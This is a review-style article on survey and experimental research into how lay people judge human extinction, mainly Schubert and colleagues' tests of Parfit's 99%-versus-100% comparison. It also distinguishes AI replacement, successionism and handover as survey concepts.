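# Lay attitudes toward human extinction and replacement by AI successors

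## What are people being asked when they are asked about extinction or replacement?

Human extinction means that no humans remain, either because everyone has died or because people have stopped reproducing. Philosophers have argued for decades about how bad this would be, but psychologists took up the subject late. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked lay people, meaning members of the public with no professional involvement in AI or the study of extinction risk. They knew of no earlier study of how lay people judge extinction morally. A newer dispute is about AI successors, meaning AI systems, or whole populations of them, that carry on civilisation after humans have died out or been displaced. Some AI researchers and technologists think such successors could be worth having even if humans died out. Whether the public agrees is a separate question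 from whether the public minds extinction, and researchers have gathered far more answers about extinction than about AI successors.

### Four separate questions

Surveys ask about one of four things: how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, how much society should spend on preventing it, and whether AI successors would make up for it. Researchers can infer very little about a person's views on the other three from their answer to one. For example, someone who thinks extinction would be the worst event in history might still oppose spending money to prevent it because they think it will not happen.

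The likelihood of extinction is a question of fact, but nobody has a firm answer to it. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh speaks of deep uncertainty because extinction would take events that are very rare or unprecedented. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for this century fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, but said they rest heavily on subjective judgement. Those estimates cover any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including extinction. Lay estimates may also depend on the answer options. The post *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* points out that a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley offered nothing lower than 1% and labelled a chance of 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". The post's own survey had people type in a percentage instead. Other surveys seem to measure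 likelihood but actually record what comes to mind. For the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, participants listed three events that could cause extinction within 100 years, and anyone who named AI counted as aware, even if they would have put the chance at one in a million.

A rating scale is a poor measure of how bad people think extinction is. In one study, Schubert and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad". Someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as a very large war and someone who thinks it is a million times worse will both tick 7. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask them to compare extinction with another outcome.

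Answers about spending depend on how likely and how bad people think extinction would be, but also on whether they think the money would help and what else it could buy. The funding question in the same study compared work on extinction risk with education, health care and social security. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies in the United States and China with 2,147 participants, shows how much answers about likelihood and priority can differ. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but the chance at which Americans thought it should become the very highest priority was around 30%. People who give extinction a low priority may still think that much would be lost.

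Most extinction surveys do not include questions about AI successors, which would require describing what comes after humans. The simplest scenario used by Schubert and colleagues describes only the death of everyone. Another adds that all human knowledge and culture "will be lost forever", which rules out a successor that preserves them. A participant who calls that outcome terrible has not given an opinion on a world in which machines run the libraries and laboratories.

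### Parfit's comparison

Much of this research builds on a comparison in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) between three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit assumed that everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. He then asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the 100% war. He wrote that most people believe the first is greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

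Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began a few thousand years ago, so a war that kills everyone would end history near its start, when survivors may otherwise have resumed it. Parfit wrote that if the whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. This is correct even if civilisation is ten thousand years old, since ten thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to 0.86 seconds of a day.

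Two groups with little else in common could accept Parfit's view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would mourn the loss of future happiness. Others, who care little about totals and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements that only later centuries could have produced. The second reason does not depend on counting lives, so a participant who sides with Parfit need not be a utilitarian.

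Parfit offered no evidence for his remark about most people. In the conference talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) treated it as a psychological hypothesis, and experiments he ran with colleagues supported it. Their terms are still used. The *first difference* is the gap in badness between no catastrophe and near-extinction, a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough to recover. The *second difference* is the gap between near-extinction and extinction. A person who judges the second difference greater finds extinction *uniquely bad*.

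That label applies to anyone who thinks the second difference is greater, even if only slightly, whereas Parfit thought it was far greater. People to whom the label doesn't apply may still think extinction is the worst thing that could happen, but think the death of most of humanity would be nearly as bad.

### The arithmetic

Schubert and colleagues made three changes to Parfit's wording for their experiments. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations that could sway the answers. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe because they saw no reason to name a cause. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable.

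Lowering the catastrophe's death toll from Parfit's 99% to 80% changes the comparison for someone who counts only deaths. *How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) puts the deaths from extinction at 8 billion. With that population, an 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and extinction kills the remaining 1.6 billion as well. The difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe is therefore four times the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. In Parfit's version it is 99 times.

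Now suppose that future lives count equally with present ones, and that the survivors of near-extinction recover fully, so that future lives are lost only in extinction. If F future lives are lost, the first difference is still 6.4 billion, and the second is 1.6 billion plus F. The second is greater when F exceeds 4.8 billion.

| Share killed in the middle outcome | First difference, in deaths | Second difference, in deaths | Ratio | Future lives needed to make the second greater |
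|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 4 to 1 | 4.8 billion |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion | 99 to 1 | 7.84 billion |

These thresholds are low. Bostrom made a cautious estimate of the human future by supposing that one billion people could live on Earth sustainably for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. At that rate, the 4.8 billion lives needed would take 480 years, and the total is about two million times as many. On these assumptions, even a person who gives a future life only a millionth of the weight of a present one should find the second difference greater. Bostrom also concluded that cutting the risk of such a loss by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

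Economic estimates can differ greatly from this. In 2004 the jurist Richard Posner put the cost of extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion. Rendall cites this figure alongside Parfit's comparison in a paper on population ethics. The total comes to $75,000 for each of 8 billion people, or six cents for each of Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

The calculations rest on assumptions that a participant may reasonably reject. One is that lives that never begin count as losses. Many people think that death harms the person who dies but that nobody is harmed when someone is never born. For them, F has a weight of zero, so the first difference stays greater however long the future might have been.

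Recovery is the other weak point. Suppose the survivors of an 80% catastrophe recover with probability p and otherwise die out. Near-extinction then also carries an expected loss of (1 − p)F future lives. The first difference becomes 6.4 billion plus (1 − p)F, and the second becomes 1.6 billion plus pF. The second is greater only if (2p − 1)F exceeds 4.8 billion, which is impossible if p is one half or less, however large F is. So a participant could value the far future exactly as Parfit did, doubt that the survivors would recover, and correctly answer that the first difference is greater. Their answer to the bare question would be the same as that of someone who never thought about the future at all.

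Bostrom also gave much larger figures, including one that assumes future minds run mainly on computers. In that case, he estimated, the reachable universe could support at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Almost all of them would be the lives of digital minds, or computer systems with subjective experience. Anyone who counts these lives in full when estimating the loss from extinction has to say whether they would still count if no humans were there to share the future with them.

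### Replacement, successionism and handover

*Replacement* is an outcome in which AI successors exist and humans no longer do. *Successionism* is the view that replacement by sufficiently worthy AI successors would be acceptable or good. *Handover* means giving AI systems control of society while humans survive and their interests are served.

Writers often blur these distinctions, and a loosely worded survey question will too. Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, reasoning that the biological species may not be what people have reason to value. Read literally, that definition might count AI successors as humanity's survival, but few members of the public would understand "humanity" that way. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two ways the present species could end. In one, people turn themselves into something else,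 for instance by uploading their minds to computers. In the other, newly built AI systems with no such link to any human take over. Torres opposes both, and also distinguishes replacement from a future in which humans and their successors coexist.

Handover causes the most confusion at present, because people at AI companies discuss it as a serious prospect. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes handover as humanity surviving but entrusting the direction of its future to AI, and treats those who would welcome extinction as a separate, smaller group. OpenAI's essay *The Silent Consensus*, which notes that the views are the author's own, considers a world in which market competition ends human primacy and humans either "benefit tremendously" or lose all influence. Neither outcome requires anyone to die. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls handover deeply unwanted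 but considers every alternative at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

Expecting an outcome is also different from approving of it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists the claim that replacement is inevitable among successionist ideas. By the definition used here, that claim alone is not successionism, since a person may think replacement certain and dread it. Teslo quotes an AI developer who saw no alternative to handover after superintelligence but said it was not the outcome he preferred. A survey item such as "AI will one day replace humans" therefore measures what participants expect. To measure approval, an item has to ask about it directly and describe the successors. *Should The Future Be Human?* makes acceptance depend on whether the successors are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals, and whether they care about things like art. A participant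 who reads only "advanced AI" has to guess at these traits.

### How the studies work

Most of the evidence on attitudes toward extinction comes from experiments using vignettes, short scenarios that participants judge. The researcher writes several versions of a vignette and randomly assigns each participant to one. Schubert and colleagues divided 1,251 British participants among five versions. The control group read the plain version, and another group read the same text with zebras in place of humans. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a gap in their answers too large to be chance must come from the text. If two texts differ in several respects, random assignment cannot show which difference caused the gap.

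Random assignment also does not make the participants typical of their country. Schubert and colleagues recruited their British participants through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up to take studies for pay, and only 35% of the final sample were women. A representative sample is one that pollsters draw from the whole population, or balance to match it on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Representativeness matters most when a study reports a single percentage rather than a comparison between groups. The Existential Risk Observatory's headline figure of 24% of "the US public" is based on 300 Prolific users. If they had been a random sample of the population, the margin of error would be about five points either way, but using volunteers adds a further error that no formula can give. A difference between randomly assigned groups is more reliable because both groups contain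 the same sort of volunteer, though people who never join such websites might react to the wording more strongly or less. The usual check is to repeat the experiment on other kinds of people, as Schubert and colleagues did with an American sample and, in a shorter form, with Oxford students.

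## Do people judge extinction much worse than near-extinction?

In every lay sample so far, only a minority has found extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they judged the difference between near-extinction and extinction to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Nearly all the evidence comes from one article, by Schubert and colleagues, and from one way of asking the question.

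The researchers first asked whether human extinction would be bad. Of 183 Americans, 143 (78%) chose "bad" over "not bad". The remaining questions used seven-point scales with a midpoint of 4. Participants averaged 6.01 on how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, and 5.69 on whether there is a moral obligation to prevent it. They averaged 5.43 on funding, where 7 meant that reducing the risk is much more important than other areas of government.

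Participants rated the badness of extinction at 5.61 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) of 2.11. That is a very wide spread, since the maximum possible with this average is about 2.5, which would require everyone to pick either 1 or 7. So there was probably a large group at or near 7, a smaller one near 1, and fewer people in between than the average suggests.

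Participants who expected a better future if humanity survives also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). The average expectation was 4.48, close to "about as good as the present world". In a preliminary study that Schubert mentioned in his 2018 talk, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. A cheerful temperament could explain both hopes for the future and dislike of extinction, and participants who called themselves optimistic did judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.32). Still, the link between expectations and judgments of extinction is a hint that people give the future some weight.

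### The two-stage task

In the main experiments, Schubert and colleagues asked people about an adapted version of Parfit's comparison. The British control group of 257 people read three one-sentence outcomes and ranked them from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of it. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst went on to a page that repeated the outcomes and asked which difference is greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Other groups read altered versions of the text, and a larger share of them chose the second difference.

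The researchers then repeated the experiment with members of the American public, Oxford students, and people devoted to reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

| Control group | Participants | Gave the expected ranking | Judged the second difference greater | Share of those asked | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 257 | 213 | 50 | 23% | 19% |
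| American public | 164 | 144 | 27 | 19% | 16% |
| Oxford students | 99 | 65 | 24 | 37% | 24% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 31 | 28 | 24 | 86% | 77% |

Parfit's guess about most people was therefore correct in all three lay samples. Of those who answered the second question, 23% of the British participants, 19% of the Americans and 37% of the Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad. If each group were a random sample, the margins of error would run from 18% to 29% for the British, 12% to 25% for the Americans and 25% to 49% for the students, all below half. Schubert and colleagues registered their plans for the British and American studies in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

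The news site ScienceAlert misreported this result, writing that most people were more bothered by the possibility of losing 80% of humanity than by losing all of it. Everyone who answered the second question had just ranked the death of all humans as the worst outcome. Most of them then said that the difference between no deaths and 80% dying is greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dying.

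### People who ranked the outcomes differently

When an audience member asked about the people who gave other rankings, Schubert put them at about 10% and said he wouldn't read too much into them, because online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand. In the published control groups, they made up 12% of the Americans, 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students, which are large shares to leave out.

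Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole Oxford figure. A second group of Oxford students read a version in which humanity, if it survives, has a very long and happy future, and only 15% of them gave an unexpected ranking. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of careless students in both groups. The longer text may have held students' attention better, but some of those who read the plain version probably meant the ranking they gave. A student might think, for example, that extinction would be better than a catastrophe that kills four-fifths of humanity and leaves the rest grieving in a ruined world.

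Someone who thinks that does not find extinction uniquely bad, so leaving such people out overstates the share who do. Among everyone in the control group, the shares fall to 19% in Britain, 16% in the United States and 24% at Oxford. The Oxford students are then close to the British public, and with groups of this size the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gap among only those who answered the second question was larger than chance would usually produce.

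Another possibility is that people with unexpected rankings clicked in the wrong order. Even if all of them would have called the second difference greater, the share giving that answer would be 37% in the British sample and 29% in the American sample, so the conclusion about the general public would still hold. Among the Oxford students the share would be 59%, so their result depends on what the 34 students who never saw the second question thought.

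### People who put existential risk first

If the task is valid, people whose main cause is preventing extinction should answer it differently from everyone else. To test this, Schubert and colleagues recruited 196 people through social media groups on existential risk and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They kept the 83 who named existential risk as their most important cause, then excluded 12 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 71, 31 read the plain version. Of those 31, 28 gave the expected ranking, and 24 of the 28 judged the second difference greater.

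With only 28 people, the margin of error runs from about 69% to 94%. Even 69% is far above every lay result, so chance does not explain the contrast. This contrast is good evidence that the task detects a real difference in outlook.

The study is much weaker evidence of how common the view is among people who work on these risks. Participants volunteered through channels where many readers would already have seen Parfit's argument, and some may have recognised the question and known which answer their friends would give. Their average age was 30, and only 14% were women. Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it, but people may also come to that judgement after they join, and the study cannot show which came first. The motive does not seem necessary, since four of the 28 named existential risk as their top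 cause and still judged the first difference greater.

### Uniquely bad means more than twice as bad

The task shows which difference a participant thinks is greater, but not by how much. Suppose a participant would score no catastrophe at 0 for badness and near-extinction at 100. The first difference, between no catastrophe and near-extinction, is then 100. The second, between near-extinction and extinction, is greater only if extinction scores above 200. So a participant counts as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they think it is *more than twice* as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity.

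A person who counts only deaths would score extinction at 125, and someone deeply troubled by the end of the species might score it at 190. Both would choose the first difference. So would someone who thinks the loss of humanity's future is as bad as four billion deaths, since that is less than the 4.8 billion needed for the second difference to equal the first.

For this reason, Schubert and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that people find near-extinction "almost as bad as extinction". If participants understood the question, about three quarters of those asked in Britain put extinction somewhere above 100 and no higher than 200. Many of them may think extinction is much worse than near-extinction, but we can't tell how many from this task.

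It is just as uninformative about the minority, since someone who scores extinction at 210 counts the same as someone who, like Parfit, would score it far higher. The 23% in Britain is best read as an upper limit on the proportion who hold Parfit's view when asked the plain question.

The forced choice also meant that participants could not answer "about equal" or "don't know". If those without a view picked at random, half of them would have chosen the second difference, which would make the minority look bigger than it is. If a fifth of the British participants guessed, for example, the share of the rest who found extinction uniquely bad would be about 17%. Misunderstanding, on the other hand, could have made the minority look smaller than it is. Few people are used to comparing two differences, and some may have thought they were being asked at which step more people die. They would then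 have chosen the first difference without making a moral judgement.

Two of the changes that Schubert and colleagues made to Parfit's wording probably made participants more likely to choose the second difference as the greater one. They lowered the death toll in the middle outcome, so participants could choose the second difference while putting less weight on the lost future. They also removed the word "peace", which would have made the first difference look larger. Parfit's prediction therefore passed a somewhat harder test than the one he described.

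### What participants had to imagine

The plain version does not mention recovery. An 80% catastrophe would leave 1.6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1900, but participants had to imagine what had killed the others and what else it had destroyed. Someone who pictures a pandemic that leaves cities and farms intact has more reason to expect a recovery than someone who pictures a nuclear winter. As the previous section showed, a person who puts the chance of recovery at one half or less should choose the first difference, however much they value the future. Schubert listed disbelief in recovery among the possible explanations for his results.

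In their study of people devoted to reducing existential risk, Schubert and colleagues also asked questions that left no doubt about recovery. They asked which of two scenarios participants would rather prevent: a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, after which the population recovers to its original size and lives on for a very long time, or a painless extinction. They also asked which scenario a government should work against, and whether participants would support a political party that worked against one or the other. Because the extinction in these questions is painless, the answers would not show how people judge the violent extinction in the main task.

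Doubts about recovery also affect whether the majority's answer should be called a mistake. Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, took the results to suggest that cognitive biases are at work and that careful reflection might help people overcome them. This follows only if the majority were making a mistake. Some of them may well have been, since reminders about the long term changed many answers. But it isn't an error of reasoning to doubt recovery or to think that nobody is wronged by never being born.

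It is uncertain how many people hold that last view. In the first study, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45, slightly above the midpoint. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola and colleagues reported that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. That work did not test views on extinction, but it makes it less likely that most people choose the first difference because they give future lives no weight.

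### Objections to the sample and the method

In a comment on a forum post about Schubert and colleagues' paper, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, questioned whether quick, hypothetical choices by Prolific users are good enough evidence of what the public thinks. It granted that such samples are probably the best available for questions like these. It was also unsure whether any particular result would have led to different recommendations. The Unjournal said it had only skimmed the paper, and it decided not to prioritise it for a full evaluation.

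The researchers largely agree with the objection about the speed of the answers. Schubert and colleagues write that the responses should not necessarily be taken as people's considered views, because participants often fail to think about the long term.

The objection about sampling has less force here than it would against an opinion poll. The main result would be wrong for the British public only if the share who find extinction uniquely bad were more than twice as high as among the British volunteers. The British and American results were also within five points of each other, even though the samples differed. Schubert and colleagues apparently recruited the British volunteers through Prolific and the Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and women made up 35% of the whole British sample and 49% of the American one. Volunteers in both samples could still differ from the public in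 the same ways, so 23% and 19% are poor estimates for whole countries, but it seems unlikely that a majority in either country finds extinction uniquely bad.

The Unjournal also read the results as a sign that lay people's gut attitudes are not "particularly extinction averse", which seems too strong. Although most people rejected a particular comparison among the three outcomes, most American participants in the first study called extinction bad and felt strongly that it needs to be prevented. Large majorities of the British and American control groups also ranked it the worst of the three.

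Another reader of the same post saw a conflict with a survey in which most people said that future generations matter as much as the present one, but the two findings are compatible. A person can believe that people born in 2300 will matter as much as anyone alive now, and so oppose burying nuclear waste where it will poison them, without thinking that never being born would be a loss to them.

The funders of Schubert and colleagues included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which both have an interest in reducing existential risk. That interest seems unlikely to have produced the baseline result, which is that most people do not share a judgement common among those who work on such risks. The researchers put their data and materials online, so others can check them.

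Three of the article's test statistics for comparisons between the British groups do not match the counts given beside them. For the version about zebras, for example, Schubert and colleagues report a chi-squared value (a measure of how far two groups differ beyond what chance would produce) of 8.82. That is the correct value for the American sample, but the British counts give about 20. In all three cases the correct value is higher than the printed one, so the evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the article suggests. These errors do not affect the control results.

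### Repeats and later studies

Schubert and colleagues mention five supplementary studies that further supported their findings. Still, the evidence is thin for a result cited so often. The team's repeats show that the result was not a fluke of one sample, but they all use the same wording. No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the two-stage task, and the published control results come only from Britain and the United States.

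Researchers have done more follow-up on whether people think extinction is bad at all. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked American and Chinese participants whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. The article appears to be the published form of *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which has the same number of studies and participants, so the two should not count as separate evidence. The team is also not entirely independent of the first one, since Caviola worked on both.

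In the two American samples, 69% and 66% called extinction bad. In China 70% did, although that sample had only 143 people after the researchers excluded 59 for failing an attention check. These shares are about ten points lower than the 78% in the 2019 study. The answer options may explain much of the gap. Participants in the 2019 study had to choose between "bad" and "not bad", while the later ones could say "neither good nor bad", and between 21% and 27% of them did.

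In the second American sample, people's answers depended heavily on the options they were given. After the three-way question, Coleman and colleagues asked the same 251 people to rate how bad extinction would be on a scale from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). The average was 5.56, almost the same as the 5.61 in 2019, and 74% answered above the midpoint. So at least 19 people who had not called extinction bad in the three-way question then rated it above the midpoint.

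Coleman and colleagues also asked participants what they had pictured. Most had assumed a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed everyone, but they were about evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. This supports the concern about the bare wording of the two-stage task, because people fill in much that the text leaves out, and they do so in different ways.

The answers to these later questions confirm the first study of 2019, but they do not test the main finding, because none of the questions asked participants to compare extinction with a catastrophe that humanity survives. Coleman and colleagues recommend comparing the prevention of extinction with work on other catastrophic risks.

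Better samples may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, which the US National Science Foundation is funding from May 2025 to April 2028. The project involves nationally representative surveys and experiments, along with focus groups and interviews. ORI plans to study responses to extinction and to global catastrophes that might lead to it, such as nuclear war, very lethal pandemics and asteroid impacts. If one survey covers both, the researchers could put Parfit's comparison to a representative sample and ask how large each difference is, as well as which is larger.

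## Why do so few people find extinction uniquely bad?

A person will find extinction uniquely bad only if they put a lot of weight on the loss of humanity's future. The earlier arithmetic about deaths also works for harm in general. Let H be the harm of killing everyone alive today, L the loss of the whole human future, and p the chance that the survivors of near-extinction recover. If killing 80% of people does 80% of the harm, the second difference is greater only when (2p − 1)L > 0.6H, so L must exceed 0.6H even if recovery is certain.

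Participants may therefore choose the first difference because they feel strongly for the victims (a high H), because they don't think about the future or don't expect much of it (a low L), or because they doubt that the survivors would recover (a low p). To test these explanations, Schubert and colleagues wrote four other versions of the text and gave each to a separate group. Only participants who gave the expected ranking saw the question about the two differences, so the table shows the share who judged the second difference greater first among those participants, then among everyone in the group.

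| Version | Britain, of those asked | US, of those asked | Britain, of everyone | US, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | 38% | 26% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | 39% | 33% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 67% | 60% |

The last two columns are a useful check because random assignment makes whole groups alike, but the groups may differ once people with unexpected rankings are excluded. Every other version still comes out above the plain one in these columns. The British test statistics contain misprints, so it is safer to calculate from the counts, which give chi-squared values of 20.1 for zebras, 30.3 for the reminder and 119.3 for the utopia. Chance alone would produce a value as high as 20.1 less than once in 100,000 tries.

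### Sympathy for the victims

Schubert and colleagues expected people to feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead human, but still to care about zebras as a species. They chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect people, unlike losing pigs or dogs. When the question was about zebras instead of humans, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 21 percentage points higher in Britain and 16 points higher in the United States.

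Someone who counts only dead zebras would still choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. The large minority who didn't must therefore value the survival of the species at more than 60% of the harm of killing every living zebra. This is good evidence that people can care about a species' survival beyond the lives of its members. It is weaker evidence that sympathy for the victims is what stops people from finding human extinction uniquely bad, because replacing humans with zebras changes more than sympathy. People are used to thinking about wild animals in terms of species, and conservation campaigns encourage them to. Also, p is probably higher for zebras, because losing most of them would leave no ruined cities and game reserves could breed the herds back.

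The sterilisation version avoids some of these problems because it is about humans. The catastrophe immediately makes 80% or 100% of the world's population unable to have children, but nobody dies. In his talk, Schubert said that this involves much less suffering than the other scenarios. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 23 points in Britain but only 10 in the United States, where chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100. That misses the usual standard for significance of 5 in 100, but the figure falls to about 4 in 100 if everyone in the two American groups is counted, including those with unexpected rankings. Sterilisation may therefore make a difference in the United States too, though any effect was probably smaller than in Britain.

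If sterilisation left most people unable to have children, the world would still have its farms, hospitals and engineers, and the 1.6 billion who could still have children would have plenty of help raising them. This makes recovery much easier to believe in than after 6.4 billion deaths. Universal sterility would also harm living people in a way that partial sterility would not, because the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it. A participant could choose the second difference for that reason alone, without considering later centuries.

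When neither catastrophe killed anyone, 53% of the British participants who saw the question and 71% of the Americans still chose the first difference. Losing the ability to have children is a serious harm, so H was not zero for them. But if grief for the dead were the main reason people usually choose the first difference, removing the deaths should have led a majority to choose the second, and it did not in either country.

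### Forgetting the future

Another group read the plain version with an added paragraph that asked them to remember the long-term consequences, with those words in bold. It explained that humanity could have a long future if it avoids extinction, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, but would have no future if it went extinct. Schubert argued that this adds no real information, because participants could have worked it out from the plain version. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 27 points in Britain and 21 in the United States, which suggests that many people had not worked it out. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, the reminder changed the minds of about a third of the British participants and a quarter of the American participants who would otherwise have chosen the first difference.

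Another possible explanation is that asking participants to remember one kind of consequence hints that it is the kind that matters, and some may answer accordingly. The Unjournal asked whether the utopian version of the study was "a bit like leading the witness". The worry applies at least as much to the reminder, which tells participants what to think about. An audience member asked Schubert whether the team had considered a version that drew attention to suffering instead, and he said they had not. That version would be a good test. If a reminder about the victims lowered the share who find extinction uniquely bad about as much as a reminder about the future raises it, participants would probably be taking their cue from the prompt.

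Another finding gives some support to the idea that people neglect the future. Reading about a utopia made little difference to people devoted to reducing existential risk. Of the 28 who read the plain version, 86% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 95% of the 37 who read the utopian one, and chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. We would expect this result if they already had the long-term future in mind, although a group that starts at 86% has little room to rise.

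Across all versions, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view, but high scorers may also be better with numbers or more likely to have come across Parfit's argument. The effect looks small. The article gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British sample, but the 0.15 beside it appears to be the regression coefficient, which would make the ratio about 1.16, close to the American ratio of 1.2. At that size, one more point on the test would raise a 23% chance of choosing the second difference to about 26%.

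Neglect cannot be the whole explanation either. Half of the British participants who saw the question and 61% of the Americans still chose the first difference, even though they had just read that extinction would leave humanity with no future.

### Expecting little of the future

The utopian version had by far the largest effect. In it, without a catastrophe, humanity lives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression. If 80% of people die, humanity eventually recovers to its original size and reaches the same future. If everyone dies, no humans ever live again and all human knowledge and culture are lost. Large majorities of the British and American participants who saw this version found extinction uniquely bad. Among the Oxford students, the share rose from 37% to 77%, or from 24% to 65% of everyone in the group.

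Schubert and colleagues try to separate the effect of a good future from the effect of thinking about the future at all. They reason that the reminder only draws attention to the future, while the utopian version also describes it as extraordinarily good. They therefore attribute the further rise, 26 points in Britain and 27 in the United States, to the quality of the future.

This does not follow, because the two versions differ in other ways. A long future and recovery are possible in the reminder but certain in the utopian version. That certainty could matter a lot. For someone who puts the chance of recovery at 75%, the term (2p − 1) is 0.5, and guaranteeing recovery raises it to 1, which doubles the weight of the future without making it any better. The utopian version also adds the loss of knowledge and culture, which could sway someone who cares about Shakespeare and physics but gives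 no thought to how many people will live. In his talk, Schubert attributed the result to recovery as well as quality. He also called the manipulation very strong and doubted that a milder one would move as many people.

Doubts about recovery could explain part of every result in the table. Surviving zebras can be bred back, partial sterility leaves society intact, the reminder mentions recovery, and the utopian version guarantees it. No group read a version in which the survivors recover and nothing else changes, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect comes from these doubts. Adding a sentence to the plain version saying that the survivors recover would settle this.

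Still, the quality of the future probably does matter. In the first American study, how good people expected the future to be was closely related to how bad they thought extinction would be. But this doesn't explain why people would see losing a future no better than the present as such a small loss. Parfit's argument does not need a utopia, because if life today is worth living, another billion years of it would be an enormous good.

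Caviola and colleagues' experiments on population ethics suggest two possible reasons. One is that people give suffering more weight than happiness. In one study, a group of Americans imagined a world in which some people always feel as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they said about 75% of the people had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. This may be partly because torture is more intense than love. In a later study, Caviola and colleagues told participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally strong, and the average requirement fell to 62%, although the most common answer was 51%. A participant who doubts that the real world meets such a requirement has little reason to regret losing a billion more years of it, whereas a world without sadness would meet any such requirement.

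The other possibility is that people judge a population partly by its average happiness. Caviola and colleagues asked 427 Americans to choose between civilisations with the same total happiness, for instance 4,000 people at +60 on a scale from −100 to +100, or 6,000 people at +40. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier one, with an average answer of 2.28 on a scale where 4 means no preference. Someone who looks only at the average would ignore the reminder, because a long future at today's level of happiness wouldn't raise the average, but would respond to the utopian version, which would raise it a great deal. Nobody in these experiments answered questions about extinction, so both explanations are conjectures, but they fit the pattern in the table better than forgetfulness alone.

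Schubert found people's pessimism encouraging for anyone hoping to change their minds, because it is easier to give people information than a new moral conviction. That may be too hopeful, since *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports that reasoned arguments did little to change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction.

### Do people care whether humanity continues?

Many people who choose the first difference may still care a great deal about humanity's survival as such, because the bar for "uniquely bad" is so high. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues looked for this concern differently, by asking people to choose between two futures with the same total number of people and the same happiness. In one, a million people live at a time for 300,000 years. In the other, a billion people live at a time for 300 years.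 Each adds up to 300 billion years of human life. People preferred the longer future.

If people cared only about the number of lives and how happy they are, they should have had no preference. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people want humanity to continue for a long time for reasons beyond the welfare of future people. However, the evidence is slight. It comes from a poster whose abstract doesn't report the number of participants or the strength of the preference, and no fuller version seems to have appeared.

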